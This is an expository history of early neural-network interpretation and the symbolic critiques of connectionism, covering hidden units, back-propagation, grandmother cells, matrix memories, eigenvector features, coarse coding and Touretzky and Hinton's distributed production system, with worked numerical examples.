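# Early attempts to interpret neural networks, and the symbolic critiques of connectionism

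## Connectionist networks and what there is to interpret in them

Connectionism is the programme of explaining thought by networks of many simple computing elements, called units, with weighted connections between them. It first flourished around 1960, lost ground to rival methods in the 1970s, and came back strongly in the 1980s. By then researchers could train a network to do a task without specifying how to do it. Training produced a long list of numbers, and some researchers began to ask what those numbers stood for. Critics asked whether the answers showed anything about the network or about minds.

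People now call this work "interpretability", but the connectionists of the 1980s talked about "internal representations" and what a unit "represents". In *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, David Bau (2024) treats a 1986 reading of a network's weights as an early example of explaining a system after training. Hansen and Rieger, in *Interpretability in intelligent systems*, ask whether the concept is new and point to more than fifty years of explainable AI.

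### A network with one hidden unit

A unit holds one number, its activity. Each connection carries another number, its weight. A positive weight means that activity in the sending unit pushes the receiving unit up, and a negative weight means that it pushes the receiving unit down. To update a unit, multiply the activity of each unit that feeds it by the weight on the connection, add the products, and subtract a threshold. In the notation of Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, the total input to unit j is

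x_j = Σ_i y_i w_ji − θ_j

where y_i is the activity of unit i, w_ji is the weight on the connection from i to j, and θ_j is the threshold of j. (Many papers use a bias instead, which is the threshold with its sign reversed.) In the simplest networks a unit is on, with activity 1, if x_j is positive, and off, with activity 0, if it isn't.

The exclusive-or problem is a good small example. The network must turn its output on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Direct connections from inputs to output can't do this, because each input alone has to push the output over its threshold, so both together push it further over when it should stay off. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) solve the problem by hand with one extra unit. The extra unit has a threshold of 1.5, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. Both inputs connect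 to the extra unit and to the output with weights of +1, and the extra unit connects to the output with a weight of −2.

| Inputs | Sum into extra unit | Extra unit | Sum into output | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | off | 0 | off |
| 1, 0 | 1 | off | 1 | on |
| 0, 1 | 1 | off | 1 | on |
| 1, 1 | 2 | on | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | off |

The extra unit is a hidden unit, meaning one that is neither input nor output, so the task doesn't specify when it should be active. Its meaning in this network is known because the designers chose it to stand for "both inputs are on". An activity pattern is the list of activities of a group of units at one moment, which researchers treat as a vector. For the bottom row of the table, the pattern over the whole network is (1, 1, 1, 0).

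Most networks of the 1980s replaced the abrupt on/off rule with a smooth one, the logistic function:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A total input of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, an input of 5 gives 0.993 and an input of −5 gives 0.007. With the small weights above, the hidden unit's activity would only rise from 0.38 to 0.62 as the second input came on. If every weight and threshold were ten times larger, it would rise from 0.007 to 0.993. Describing a logistic unit as "on" or "off" is therefore an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the size of the weights.

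### Back-propagation

Back-propagation, the learning procedure that made connectionism popular, removes the need to set thousands of weights by hand. It starts with small random weights. It then presents an input and computes activities layer by layer up to the output. Next it measures the error, half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs, and works backwards, using the chain rule to compute an error signal δ for each unit. For an output unit with target t, δ is (t − y)y(1 − y). For hidden unit j, it is y_j(1 − y_j) Σ_k δ_k w_kj, so a hidden unit's signal depends on the signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight on the connection. Each weight w_ji then changes by a small multiple of δ_j y_i, which lowers the error a little, and this cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

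None of this specifies what a hidden unit is for. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) brought the method to a wide audience in a short paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They observed that determining when the hidden units should be active "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". Paul Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, wrote that the network itself "decides" what its hidden units compute. The quotation marks are his, and they are needed because training only adjusts the weights to reduce error, and whatever the hidden units end up responding to is a by-product. As a result, the designer no longer knew what the hidden units were doing and had to examine the network to find out.

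The exclusive-or problem shows why it matters to look inside a network. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network with the same layout as the hand-built one, and it reached a solution after 558 sweeps through the four input patterns. Its hidden unit comes on when neither input is on and shuts off the output through a weight of about −9.4. Direct negative weights from the inputs handle the case where both are on. The two networks give the same four answers, so comparing their outputs could not reveal that their hidden units respond to opposite inputs.

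### Local and distributed representation

A local representation uses one unit for each thing, while a distributed representation uses a pattern over many units, each of which takes part in many patterns. A network in the same chapter by Rumelhart and colleagues contains both. It has eight input units, three hidden units and eight output units, and must turn on the output unit that matches the active input unit. The input code is local, so the third item is represented by turning on the third unit and leaving the other seven off. The eight items need a more compact code in the three hidden units, and training produced a distributed one. The second item became (0, 1, 0), the third (1, 1, 0), the fourth (1, 1, 1) and the fifth (0, 1, 1).

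The middle hidden unit is on for items two to five and off for the rest, but it doesn't stand for any property those four items share, because the task gave none of the eight items any properties. The other two hidden units settled at half-strength for some items (the first item is (0.5, 0, 0)), although a code of only zeros and ones would have been enough. An analyst who expected every unit to be a yes-or-no feature would misread these two units.

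Hinton thought that much of the confusion about the distinction between local and distributed representations came from forgetting that it is relative to a vocabulary. A representation counts as distributed if a single term in some descriptive language corresponds to a pattern over many units. In a language with a word for "item two, three, four or five", the middle unit would be a local representation of that word's meaning. Nobody can therefore tell from the wiring alone whether a representation is local or distributed.

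The choice between local and distributed codes still matters in practice. Hinton credited distributed codes with efficiency, resistance to damage, and better generalisation when the weights capture real regularities in the task. One such scheme is coarse coding, in which units respond to broad, overlapping sets of items. However, distributed codes make it hard to represent several things at once. Local codes let a designer set the weights by hand, because each weight corresponds to a relation between two nameable things.

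### Three things to inspect

An analyst facing a trained network could examine its weights, record its activities, or damage it and watch what went wrong.

The weights of the symmetry network in the 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues can be interpreted almost completely. Six input units form a row, and the output unit should come on if the row is the same from either end. The network has two hidden units and was trained with 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible rows. The weights from the six inputs into one hidden unit were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Weights at mirror positions cancel, so a symmetric row sends a total of zero. Both hidden units have a negative bias and then stay off, and the output unit, which has a positive bias, comes on. The sizes of the weights are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives each of the eight possible half-rows a different sum, so only its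 own mirror image can cancel it. The second hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so it comes on for the asymmetric rows that give the first a negative total. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams admitted in their longer chapter that this solution was more elegant than any they had thought of beforehand. The problem is also very small, with every possible input included in training and few enough weights to print in one diagram.

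Activities can be easier to read than weights. The chapter also reports a network with four inputs and four hidden units that learned parity, which means telling odd numbers of active inputs from even ones. Its hidden pattern depended only on how many inputs were on, not which ones: 1111 for none, 1011 for one, 1010 for two, 0010 for three and 0000 for four. The hidden layer was counting the inputs that were off, with one more hidden unit turning off for each additional input that was on.

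Removing a unit also gives evidence about what it does for the rest of the network. Without its hidden unit, the hand-built exclusive-or network fails only when both inputs are on, while the trained one fails only when both are off. The intact networks give the same outputs, but the damaged ones fail on different inputs, as the reading of each hidden unit predicts. Removing a unit tells an analyst less in larger distributed networks because, as Hinton notes, minor damage does little harm when a network spreads each association over many connections.

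### Programs that come with labels

The approach that connectionism challenged did not seem to need this interpretive work. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon described thinking as the work of a physical symbol system. Such a system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, expressions built from those symbols, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. They hypothesized that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They also argued that programs are not black boxes, because people design them and can look inside. If a theorem prover bogs down, researchers can find the flaw by running it a few times and reading the code, without building a hundred copies and doing statistics on them.

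The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn defended the same approach, which they called Classical. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* compares two simple machines. The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever one of the form "P&Q" appears, it writes "P". Given "A&B", it writes "A". The machine operates on the same symbols that a person reads, so changing the symbols changes what it does. The other machine is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". These labels exist only in the diagram, so the network would run the same way if someone swapped or erased them.

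This holds for real models too. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite a well-known network for the Necker cube, the line drawing that flips between two views. Each unit in the network is labeled with a visual feature in one view or the other. Their main complaint is that such units have no parts, so they don't explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. But the remark about labels matters for interpretation whether or not that argument is right, because a label in a network is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

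Alan Turing anticipated the difficulty in 1950. Bau quotes his remark that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

### From *Perceptrons* to 1991

Accounts usually start in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, an exact analysis of what networks without hidden units can't do. They knew that hidden units would remove the limits, but nobody had a learning rule for hidden units as dependable as the one for simpler networks. According to MIT News, the book had "a chilling effect on neural-net research". In *One AI or Many?*, on the Daily Papert site, Papert complained that the legend that grew up around this gave him a part in "a romantic story" that adds to connectionism's glamour.

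Work continued through the 1970s on associative memories, networks that store pairs of patterns and mostly have no hidden units. Hinton and James Anderson edited a collection on them in 1981. That December, Rumelhart, Hinton and the psychologist James McClelland decided to write a book about network models, which they expected to take six months. A discussion group began meeting twice a week in San Diego in January 1982. The two-volume book, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), has a preface dated December 1985. David Parker and Yann Le Cun had meanwhile independently developed learning rules similar to back-propagation. The short paper on back-propagation appeared in *Nature* in October 1986.

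Smolensky's article and Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique both appeared in 1988, and Stevan Harnad's paper on symbol grounding followed in 1990. By 1991 critics were asking whether a network that performs a task explains anything about that task.

Smolensky belonged to the San Diego group and advocated connectionism, which he expected to bring the most significant progress on the mind/body problem in several millennia. But he denied that networks can be described exactly in everyday concepts, because he thought single units stood for something finer than those concepts. He also listed doubts about connectionism, including that its models are "quite difficult to analyze" for the high-level properties that a theory of human competence needs.

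Harnad (1990), a psychologist then at Princeton, criticised both camps in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that networks are not symbol systems, but he also saw the Classical machine's convenient labels as part of the trouble, because the symbols in a purely symbolic program mean something only to the people who read them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that the grounding problem itself was aimed only at symbolic AI. Harnad proposed a hybrid in which networks learn to pick out categories of things from sensory input and symbols name those categories.

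## Single cells and associative memories in the 1970s

The connectionists of the 1980s inherited two ways of interpreting a network. Physiologists had studied one cell at a time, looking for the stimulus that made it fire. Modellers of memory had studied how the whole matrix of connections transformed a pattern of activity, and they didn't expect any single cell or connection to mean much.

### Barlow's neuron doctrine

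The practice of interpreting networks one cell at a time grew out of electrode recordings. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that the frog's retina has five classes of output cell, each responding to its own pattern of light in space and time. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969), the physiologist Horace Barlow described this as "feature extraction", which engineers were coming to regard as a necessary first step in recognising complex patterns. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel also found cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys that respond to bars and edges at a particular angle.

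In 1972 Barlow turned such findings into a theory, which he called a neuron doctrine. He stated it as five "dogmas" and made them "dogmatic and incautious" on purpose, so that they would be clear and testable. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, quotes them in full. In shortened form they are:

1. To understand how the nervous system works, it is enough to describe what each cell transmits to other cells and how it responds to what they transmit. Nothing else is "looking at" this activity.
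2. Fewer cells are active at higher levels of a sensory pathway. The system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active cells as possible.
3. A cell's trigger feature, the stimulus that makes it fire, matches some regularity in what the senses receive. Experience shapes it, as well as genes.
4. Active high-level cells "directly and simply cause the elements of our perception".
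5. A cell's firing rate codes certainty. A high rate means high confidence that the cause of the percept is really there.

If Barlow was right, finding a high-level cell's trigger feature tells us what that cell contributes to perception. Anderson, Silverstein and colleagues disagreed with him. Their 1977 paper, *Distinctive Features, Categorical Perception, and Probability Learning*, reports his estimate that a complex scene makes as few as 1,000 cells fire in the visual cortex. Barlow thought each of these cells conveyed about as much as a word.

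This position soon became the subject of a joke. The neuroscientist Charles Gross's *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (2002) traces it to a story that Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. A brain surgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether she is alive or stuffed, upside down or in caricature. He removes them from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy still remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The story takes the idea of one label per cell literally. If certain cells stand only for Portnoy's mother, removing them should erase his memory of her and leave his other memories intact.

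The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had proposed such cells in earnest in 1967, under the name "gnostic" units. Barlow thought a single cell was not enough to represent a percept, because a percept varies in too many ways. He proposed a small number of cells for each percept and called them "cardinal" cells, because cardinals rank below the pope and are more numerous. The name plays on William James's "pontifical" cell of 1890, a single cell to which all consciousness was supposed to attach.

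In the early 1970s Gross and colleagues found cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that fired selectively to hands and to faces. For some time these were the best evidence for grandmother cells. But even the most selective face cells usually respond, more weakly, to a variety of other faces. Gross concluded that a particular grandmother may correspond to an ensemble of specialised cells. This is closer to Barlow's cardinal cells than to the grandmother cells in Lettvin's joke, although the graded responses mean that one cell isn't enough to identify a face.

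### Orientation-sensitive cells in a simulated cortex

Barlow's third dogma did not explain how a cell acquires its trigger feature. Hubel and Wiesel had suggested that genes fix the wiring. In *Self-Organization of Orientation Sensitive Cells in the Striate Cortex*, von der Malsburg (1973) used a computer simulation to show that a simple learning rule could account for much of a cell's sensitivity to orientation.

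His model has 169 excitatory cells in a hexagonal sheet, each paired with an inhibitory cell. An active excitatory cell excites its immediate neighbours, and an active inhibitory cell suppresses excitatory cells one place further out, so activity tends to form small clusters. Input comes from a "retina" of 19 fibres, each connected to every excitatory cell with strengths that start out random. Each of the nine stimuli switches on seven fibres that together resemble a bar of light at a different orientation.

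After each stimulus, the connection from fibre i to cell k grows in proportion to the activity of both:

s_ik → s_ik + h A_i E_k

Here A_i is the fibre's activity, E_k is the cell's output and h is a small constant. The program then rescales all the connections into cell k so that their sum stays the same. When a cell fires for one bar, its connections from that bar's fibres therefore grow stronger and its other connections weaken, so it fires more strongly when the bar appears again.

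Von der Malsburg examined the result much as a physiologist would. For each cell he could plot a tuning curve of its excitation in response to each of the nine bars. He drew a cell's 19 incoming connections in the layout of the retina to see which bars had shaped them. He also mapped the sheet, with a short line at each cell showing its preferred orientation. In the table below, one round means one presentation of all nine bars.

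| | No response | One range of orientations | Separate ranges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before learning | 12 cells | 87 cells | 70 cells |
| After 20 rounds | 43 cells | 118 cells | 8 cells |
| After 100 rounds | 21 cells | 147 cells | 1 cell |

Neighbouring cells also came to prefer similar orientations, as they do in real cortex, though nobody had built that in.

As the top row shows, about half the cells looked orientation-sensitive before any learning. Neighbouring bars share fibres, so a cell that happens to respond to one bar will often respond to the next. Finding a tuned cell is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a feature. The increase from 87 tuned cells to 147 is better evidence, as is the near-disappearance of cells that responded to separate ranges.

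After 100 rounds, 132 of the 147 tuned cells responded to two, three or four neighbouring bar orientations, and only 8 responded to just one. What a cell responded to also depended on the cells around it. One cell responded to nothing for the first 20 rounds, then rapidly acquired a steep tuning curve once its neighbours occasionally pushed it over threshold. In 20 other cases, inhibition from nearby cells suppressed a second range of orientations to which the cell would otherwise have responded. Von der Malsburg concluded that one had to think in terms of collective networks, even though his plots showed one cell at a time.

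He also remarked that the arrangement of the 19 fibres on the page makes no difference to the simulation, because every fibre connects to every cell. Only which fibres the stimuli share matters. If the same fibres were scattered at random over the retina, every cell would behave exactly as before, but nobody would call the cells orientation-sensitive. In the model, "orientation" describes only how the experimenter laid out the inputs, whereas in a real eye it refers to a physical layout.

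The trained network was also selective as a whole. Its average output for the nine training bars rose from 0.25 to 1.8, while its output for unfamiliar patterns that shared at most two fibres with any bar fell below the untrained level. Von der Malsburg described such a network as a filter, a word that memory researchers were also using.

### Memories stored in a matrix

The case for looking at all the connections together came partly from studies of brain damage. The psychologist Karl Lashley had removed pieces of cortex from rats and found that the total amount removed best explained how badly they did on various tasks. In 1950 he wrote that limited regions may be essential for a memory, but that the parts within such a region are equivalent and the same neurons take part in countless other memories. By the 1980s, as Feldman notes, physiologists had found too much specialised structure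 for anyone to believe this of the whole cortex. Lashley's view remained an open hypothesis for the "higher" areas.

David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins described a simple memory of this kind in 1969. Input lines cross output lines, with a switch at each crossing. Storing a pair of patterns turns on every switch where an active input line crosses an active output line. When the input pattern is activated again, each output line fires if enough active input lines connect to it through switches that are on. The same grid can store many pairs, and one switch may belong to several of them.

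Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson, working separately, published versions in 1972 with graded connections. Suppose an input pattern f should produce an output pattern g. Set the weight from input unit j to output unit i to the product g(i)f(j). This is the outer product of the two vectors, which mathematicians write gfᵀ. To store several pairs, add up their matrices. For a small example, take two input units and two output units, with these pairs:

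- f₁ = (0.6, 0.8) should give g₁ = (1, 2)
- f₂ = (0.8, −0.6) should give g₂ = (3, −1)

| Weight | From pair 1 | From pair 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 to output 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0.8 | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

When the input is f₁, output 1 receives 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1, and output 2 receives 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2. These values match g₁ exactly, and f₂ likewise produces exactly g₂. But the second weight, −1.0, is negative even though the first pair contributed a positive amount to it, so someone who inspected only that weight would get the first association backwards.

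Recall is perfect here because both inputs have length 1 and are orthogonal, meaning that their overlap, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding, is zero: 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. If the inputs overlap, the output for one includes part of the output stored for the other, which engineers call cross-talk. For example, if f₂ were (1, 0), its overlap with f₁ would be 0.6, and f₁ would produce g₁ + 0.6g₂ = (2.8, 1.4) instead of (1, 2).

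Anderson and colleagues stored four pairs in a network with eight input and eight output units and got all four back exactly. They wrote that asking about any particular element of the matrix is "pointless in relation to the information stored". To test the matrix as a whole, they fed in 1,000 random vectors of length 1 and measured the length of each output. About 96% of these were shorter than the two longest stored outputs, so a long output usually meant a familiar input. This crude test failed for the shortest stored output, which was longer than only 45% of the random ones.

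### Distinctive features as eigenvectors

If no single weight or cell means anything, an analyst needs some other unit of description. Anderson and colleagues found one by connecting a group of neurons to itself. They were looking for the "distinctive features" of linguistics, a short list of contrasts, such as voiced or voiceless and nasal or oral, that identifies each speech sound. They argued that physiologists and psychologists meant different things by "feature", although it seemed natural to look for a cell for each one. Cells in the visual cortex are selective, but each responds to several aspects of a stimulus. In the bullfrog, whose mating call has two peaks of sound energy, researchers had found cells tuned to one peak or the other but none in the midbrain or medulla that required both.

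In their model, a pattern x is multiplied by a feedback matrix A at each step, and the result adds to what is already there:

x(t+1) = x(t) + Ax(t)

An eigenvector of A is a pattern that A stretches or shrinks without changing its direction, and its eigenvalue is the factor. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.3 grows by 30% a step, and one with eigenvalue 0.1 by 10%. Left alone, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue takes over. Real neurons can't fire without limit, so the model cuts off any activity that goes past a ceiling or a floor. A pattern can then move only within a box, and it usually ends up in a corner. (The model's name is "brain-state-in-a-box".)

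A network of two units, with weights that start at zero, shows how it works. Under the outer-product rule with a small learning constant of 0.05, each presentation of the pattern (1, 1) adds 0.05 to all four weights, including each unit's connection to itself. Each presentation of (1, −1) adds 0.05 to the self-connections and subtracts 0.05 from the connections between the units. After three presentations of (1, 1) and one of (1, −1), each self-connection is 0.2 and each connection between the units is 0.1. Applying the weight matrix A to (1, 1) gives (0.3, 0.3), and applying it to (1, −1) gives (0.1, −0.1). Both patterns are therefore eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues, 0.3 and 0.1, are proportional to how often each was presented.

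Now start the network at (0.5, −0.1), with limits at 1 and −1.

| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.100 |
| 1 | 0.590 | −0.070 |
| 2 | 0.701 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 0.839 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 1 (limit) | 0.132 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.258 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 (limit) |

Unit 2 starts negative and ends fully positive because the more common pattern has stronger feedback. A start at (0.5, −0.4) settles at (1, −1) instead, though it takes 19 steps. The network converts a messy input into one of its standard forms. Its two features are "the units agree" and "the units disagree", and neither can be identified from one unit alone, since unit 1 ends at 1 in both runs.

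Anderson and colleagues proposed that the distinctive features of such a system are the eigenvectors with large positive eigenvalues. They also had a statistical reason for this choice. If the inputs average to zero, A is proportional to their covariance matrix, and its eigenvectors are the principal components, the directions along which the inputs differ most. So the features that feedback amplifies are also the most useful for telling inputs apart.

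They tried the model on nine vowels, each coded as eight numbers from a bank of frequency filters. At first several vowels ended in the same corner. After about 20,000 presentations each vowel had its own corner, and the network reached it in seven steps. They also simulated categorical perception, the finding that listeners hear a smooth series of sounds between /b/ and /p/ as an abrupt switch. They ran the model 100 times from each of 16 starting points spaced evenly between two features, with random noise added. With moderate noise the curves looked much like published data from human listeners.

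These results give only limited support to the feature reading. In the categorical perception simulation, the researchers chose the two eigenvectors themselves, so it tested the feedback and the box, not whether learning finds sensible features. The vowel result shows that the network can separate vowels, but not that its eigenvectors correspond to the features linguists list, such as voicing. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that the data to test the theory decisively did not exist.

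Eigenvectors define a unique set of features only when their eigenvalues differ. If (1, 1) and (1, −1) had occurred equally often in the small example, the connections between the units would have cancelled to zero and the self-connections would have been equal. Every pattern would then have been an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, and the analyst could have called any two perpendicular directions the features.

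### The case for one unit per concept

Other modellers still assigned meaning to single units. McClelland (1988) credits the term "connectionist models" to Feldman and his colleague Dana Ballard at the University of Rochester. In 1982 Feldman and Ballard introduced a general connectionist model as an alternative to theories based on serial computers, and addressed the representation of complex concepts, among other problems. In 1986 Feldman set out the arguments about neural coding at length.

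One argument for using single units to represent concepts started from speed. People can react in a few hundred milliseconds, only about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to switch. The brain has no time for a long program, so its knowledge must be built fairly directly into its wiring. Neurons also transmit little information. By Feldman's estimate, one firing at 100 spikes per second carries about five bits, enough for one letter of the alphabet. That is too little to describe a horse, but a unit that stands for a horse only has to signal that it is active. Speed alone doesn't favour single units over patterns, though. Anderson and colleagues also started from the slowness of neurons, and concluded that the brain must work with large parallel operations on whole patterns.

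Readability is a better argument. Feldman's example is a simplified version of a network by Lokendra Shastri that helps someone order wine. It has a unit for each concept, such as "ham", "salty" and "pink", and for each property, such as "has-taste". Each intermediate unit connects three of these units and turns on when two of them are active. When "ham" and "has-taste" are active, exactly one intermediate unit receives two active inputs, and it turns on the answer, "salty". The same connections work in reverse, so the network can classify a salty, pink food as ham. Every step has a name, so a reader could trace a wrong answer to the faulty connection. Feldman thought this explicitness made specific theories easier to state and test.

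Such models are readable because a designer supplies the names, so this does not help in interpreting a network that has organised itself. Feldman acknowledged that some scientists rejected such models for being this explicit, arguing that one can wire up any theory this way without learning anything general about intelligence. They also asked how a hard-wired system could develop in a living brain.

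A common objection was that a concept would be lost when its neuron died. Feldman, who estimated that about 100,000 neurons die each day, replied that the brain could keep three or five copies of each unit. He put the chance of losing two copies in a lifetime at about one in ten million, which looks much too low. With 100 billion neurons, his death rate removes about 2.5% of them over 70 years, so the chance of losing at least two of three copies is roughly 1 in 500. But the chance of losing all three is only about 1 in 60,000, so his reply still works.

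The combinatorial objection is much harder to answer. Vision is sensitive to at least orientation, intensity, hue, depth, motion and size. With ten values for each, one unit per combination would require 10⁶ units at every point in the visual field. Covering about 10⁶ points would then take 10¹² units, ten times the number of neurons in the brain. Concepts raise the same problem, since the brain may have room for a grandmother unit, but not for one for grandmother at every age, in every outfit and every position. By contrast, 100 on/off units have about 10³⁰ possible patterns. Feldman accepted that this ruled out a strict rule of one unit per concept and turned to a form of coarse coding, which cut the count in his example from 1,000,000 units per point to 1,920.

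Feldman argued that changing the axes does not turn a distributed code into a local one in networks with thresholds. The two-unit network above supports him. If "agree" and "disagree" replace the two units as coordinates, each feature becomes a single number, as in a local code. But as the network moves from (0.5, −0.1) to (1, 1), the "disagree" component grows by a tenth at each step until unit 1 reaches its limit, then shrinks to zero. Because the limit applies to units rather than features, the features stop being independent as soon as a unit reaches it. Feldman added that no change of axes could give every concept its own coordinate unless the concepts were independent, and therefore few.

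Feldman was equally critical of memories that spread every concept over every unit. If grandmother and the White House are presented together, their patterns garble each other. Willshaw had calculated how many units could be active per concept if a separate detector had to recognise each pattern reliably. The number grows only as the logarithm of the size of the memory, so a network of a million units should use about 20 per concept. Feldman found this "suspiciously close" to the number he would have chosen by starting with single units and adding spares.

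## Symbols as patterns over many units

Feldman turned to coarse coding to save units. In *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart went further, arguing that broadly tuned units can specify an item more accurately than the same number of narrowly tuned ones, even though an observer learns less from any single unit. If they were right, a network could represent a symbol as a pattern over many units, with no unit reserved for it.

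### Coarse coding

Hinton and colleagues' main example is the position of a dot on a plane. Suppose one group of units covers horizontal positions and another covers vertical positions, with a narrow strip for each unit. A dot turns on one unit in each group. This scheme needs few units, but two dots turn on two units in each group, and the active units don't indicate which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. They called this the binding problem. Giving each small square of the plane its own unit avoids the problem but requires many more units. A square grid of n units has only √n rows, so 1,000 units distinguish about 32 positions along each axis.

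Coarse coding covers the plane with large, overlapping circles, one for each unit. A unit is on whenever the dot is inside its circle, so the set of active units changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a circle. Hinton and colleagues defined accuracy as the number of different patterns that appear as the dot moves a standard distance along a straight line. The line cuts every circle whose centre lies within one radius r of it, so accuracy grows with both the number of circles and their size. In a space of k dimensions, accuracy a follows

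a ∝ n r^(k−1)

For example, if 1,000 circles of radius 0.1 are scattered over a square with sides of length 1, a line across the square cuts about 200 of them, ignoring what happens near the borders. The line enters and leaves each circle, so the pattern changes about 400 times along it, whereas the local code distinguishes only 32 positions. About 31 units are on at any point. Each one narrows the dot's position only to a circle covering 3% of the square, but the region where all 31 circles overlap is tiny. The advantage of broad tuning grows with the number of dimensions. An edge segment in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, so doubling the radius improves accuracy by a factor of 32.

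This affects how to interpret recordings from real cells. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to complex features often have fairly large receptive fields, and many researchers took this as a first step towards recognising a thing wherever it appears. Hinton and colleagues suggested that the large fields might instead help pinpoint where the feature is. Researchers can't tell which interpretation is right by recording from one cell at a time, because the precision would come only from the overlap between different cells' fields.

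In coarse coding, if many dots crowd together, nearly every unit comes on and the pattern no longer identifies them. As a rule of thumb, the circles should be about as wide as the gaps between dots that are present together. Neighbouring dots also turn on similar sets of units, so they tend to have similar effects on the rest of the network. That is fine when similar positions call for similar responses, as they usually do in spatial tasks.

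The scheme does not require a continuous space. For separate items, such as words, a unit's receptive field is a set of items, and the active units together identify the one item that belongs to all their sets. Hinton and colleagues tested this by training a network to link the spellings of words to arbitrary meanings, a task that seems to favour local units. The network had 30 letter units, 20 intermediate units and 30 meaning units, and it learned 20 three-letter words whose meanings were random patterns. After long training it produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time.

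Removing any one intermediate unit typically caused a few more errors on several words, whereas removing a grandmother cell would wipe out one word entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were exactly the meaning of another word. Hinton and colleagues compared this to deep dyslexia, in which a brain-damaged patient may read "peach" as "apricot".

In a test that gave the network less time to settle, they also added noise to every connection of the intermediate units, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. When they retrained the network with a few words left out, it improved on the omitted words too, although no word's meaning gave any clue to another's. Every weight helps to encode many words, so correcting the weights for some words removes noise that was harming the others. They called this recovery a "qualitative signature" of distributed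 representations. This signature is useful because an experimenter can look for it without knowing what any unit stands for.

### A memory for triples

A production system is a program made of if-then rules that act on a working memory of facts. It is a standard tool of symbolic AI, and critics of connectionism often argued that networks weren't powerful enough for that kind of reasoning. In 1985, Touretzky and Hinton responded in *Symbols Among the Neurons* with a production system built as a network. They described the system, which they named DCPS, in full in *A Distributed Connectionist Production System* (1988).

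Each fact in DCPS is a triple of letters, such as (F A B). The alphabet has 25 letters, A to Y, which gives 25³ = 15,625 possible triples. A local code would need a unit for each of them, although only about half a dozen triples are usually in memory at once. DCPS uses 2,000 units instead. Every unit has a table of six letters for each of the three positions, and its receptive field consists of all 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 triples that the table can form. One unit has this table:

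| First letter | Second letter | Third letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C, F, M, Q, S, W | A, E, H, K, T, Y | B, D, J, M, P, R |

Its field includes (F A B) and (C K R), but not (F C D), because C is missing from the middle column. The chance that a unit's field includes a particular triple is (6/25)³, or about 1.4%, so each triple falls in the fields of about 28 of the 2,000 units. Touretzky and Hinton called these units the triple's receptors.

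Turning on all of a triple's receptors stores it, and turning them off deletes it. The percentage of its receptors that are on indicates whether it is present. After Touretzky and Hinton stored (F A B) and (F C D), 55 units were on, including one receptor that the two triples shared. Both stored triples had 100% of their receptors on. The next highest, (F N B), had 42%, and the average over all 15,625 triples was 2.7%. They suggested counting a triple as present if at least 75% of its receptors are on.

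### Overlap and blurring

The tables determine how much two triples overlap. The chance that a column contains one particular letter is 6/25 = 0.24, and the chance that it contains two particular letters is 6/25 × 5/24 = 0.05. The average number of receptors that two triples share is the product of the chances for the three positions, multiplied by 2,000.

| Positions with the same letter | Calculation | Shared receptors |
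| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 0.24³ × 2,000 | 27.65 |
| Two | 0.24² × 0.05 × 2,000 | 5.76 |
| One | 0.24 × 0.05² × 2,000 | 1.2 |
| None | 0.05³ × 2,000 | 0.25 |

These figures account for Touretzky and Hinton's results. With (F A B) and (F C D) in memory, (F A X) should have 5.76 receptors turned on by the first triple and 1.2 by the second, or about 6.8 in all after subtracting a small overlap. An unrelated triple such as (G S Q) should have about 0.5. Touretzky and Hinton reported averages of seven for triples that shared two letters with a stored triple and about 0.4 for triples that shared none.

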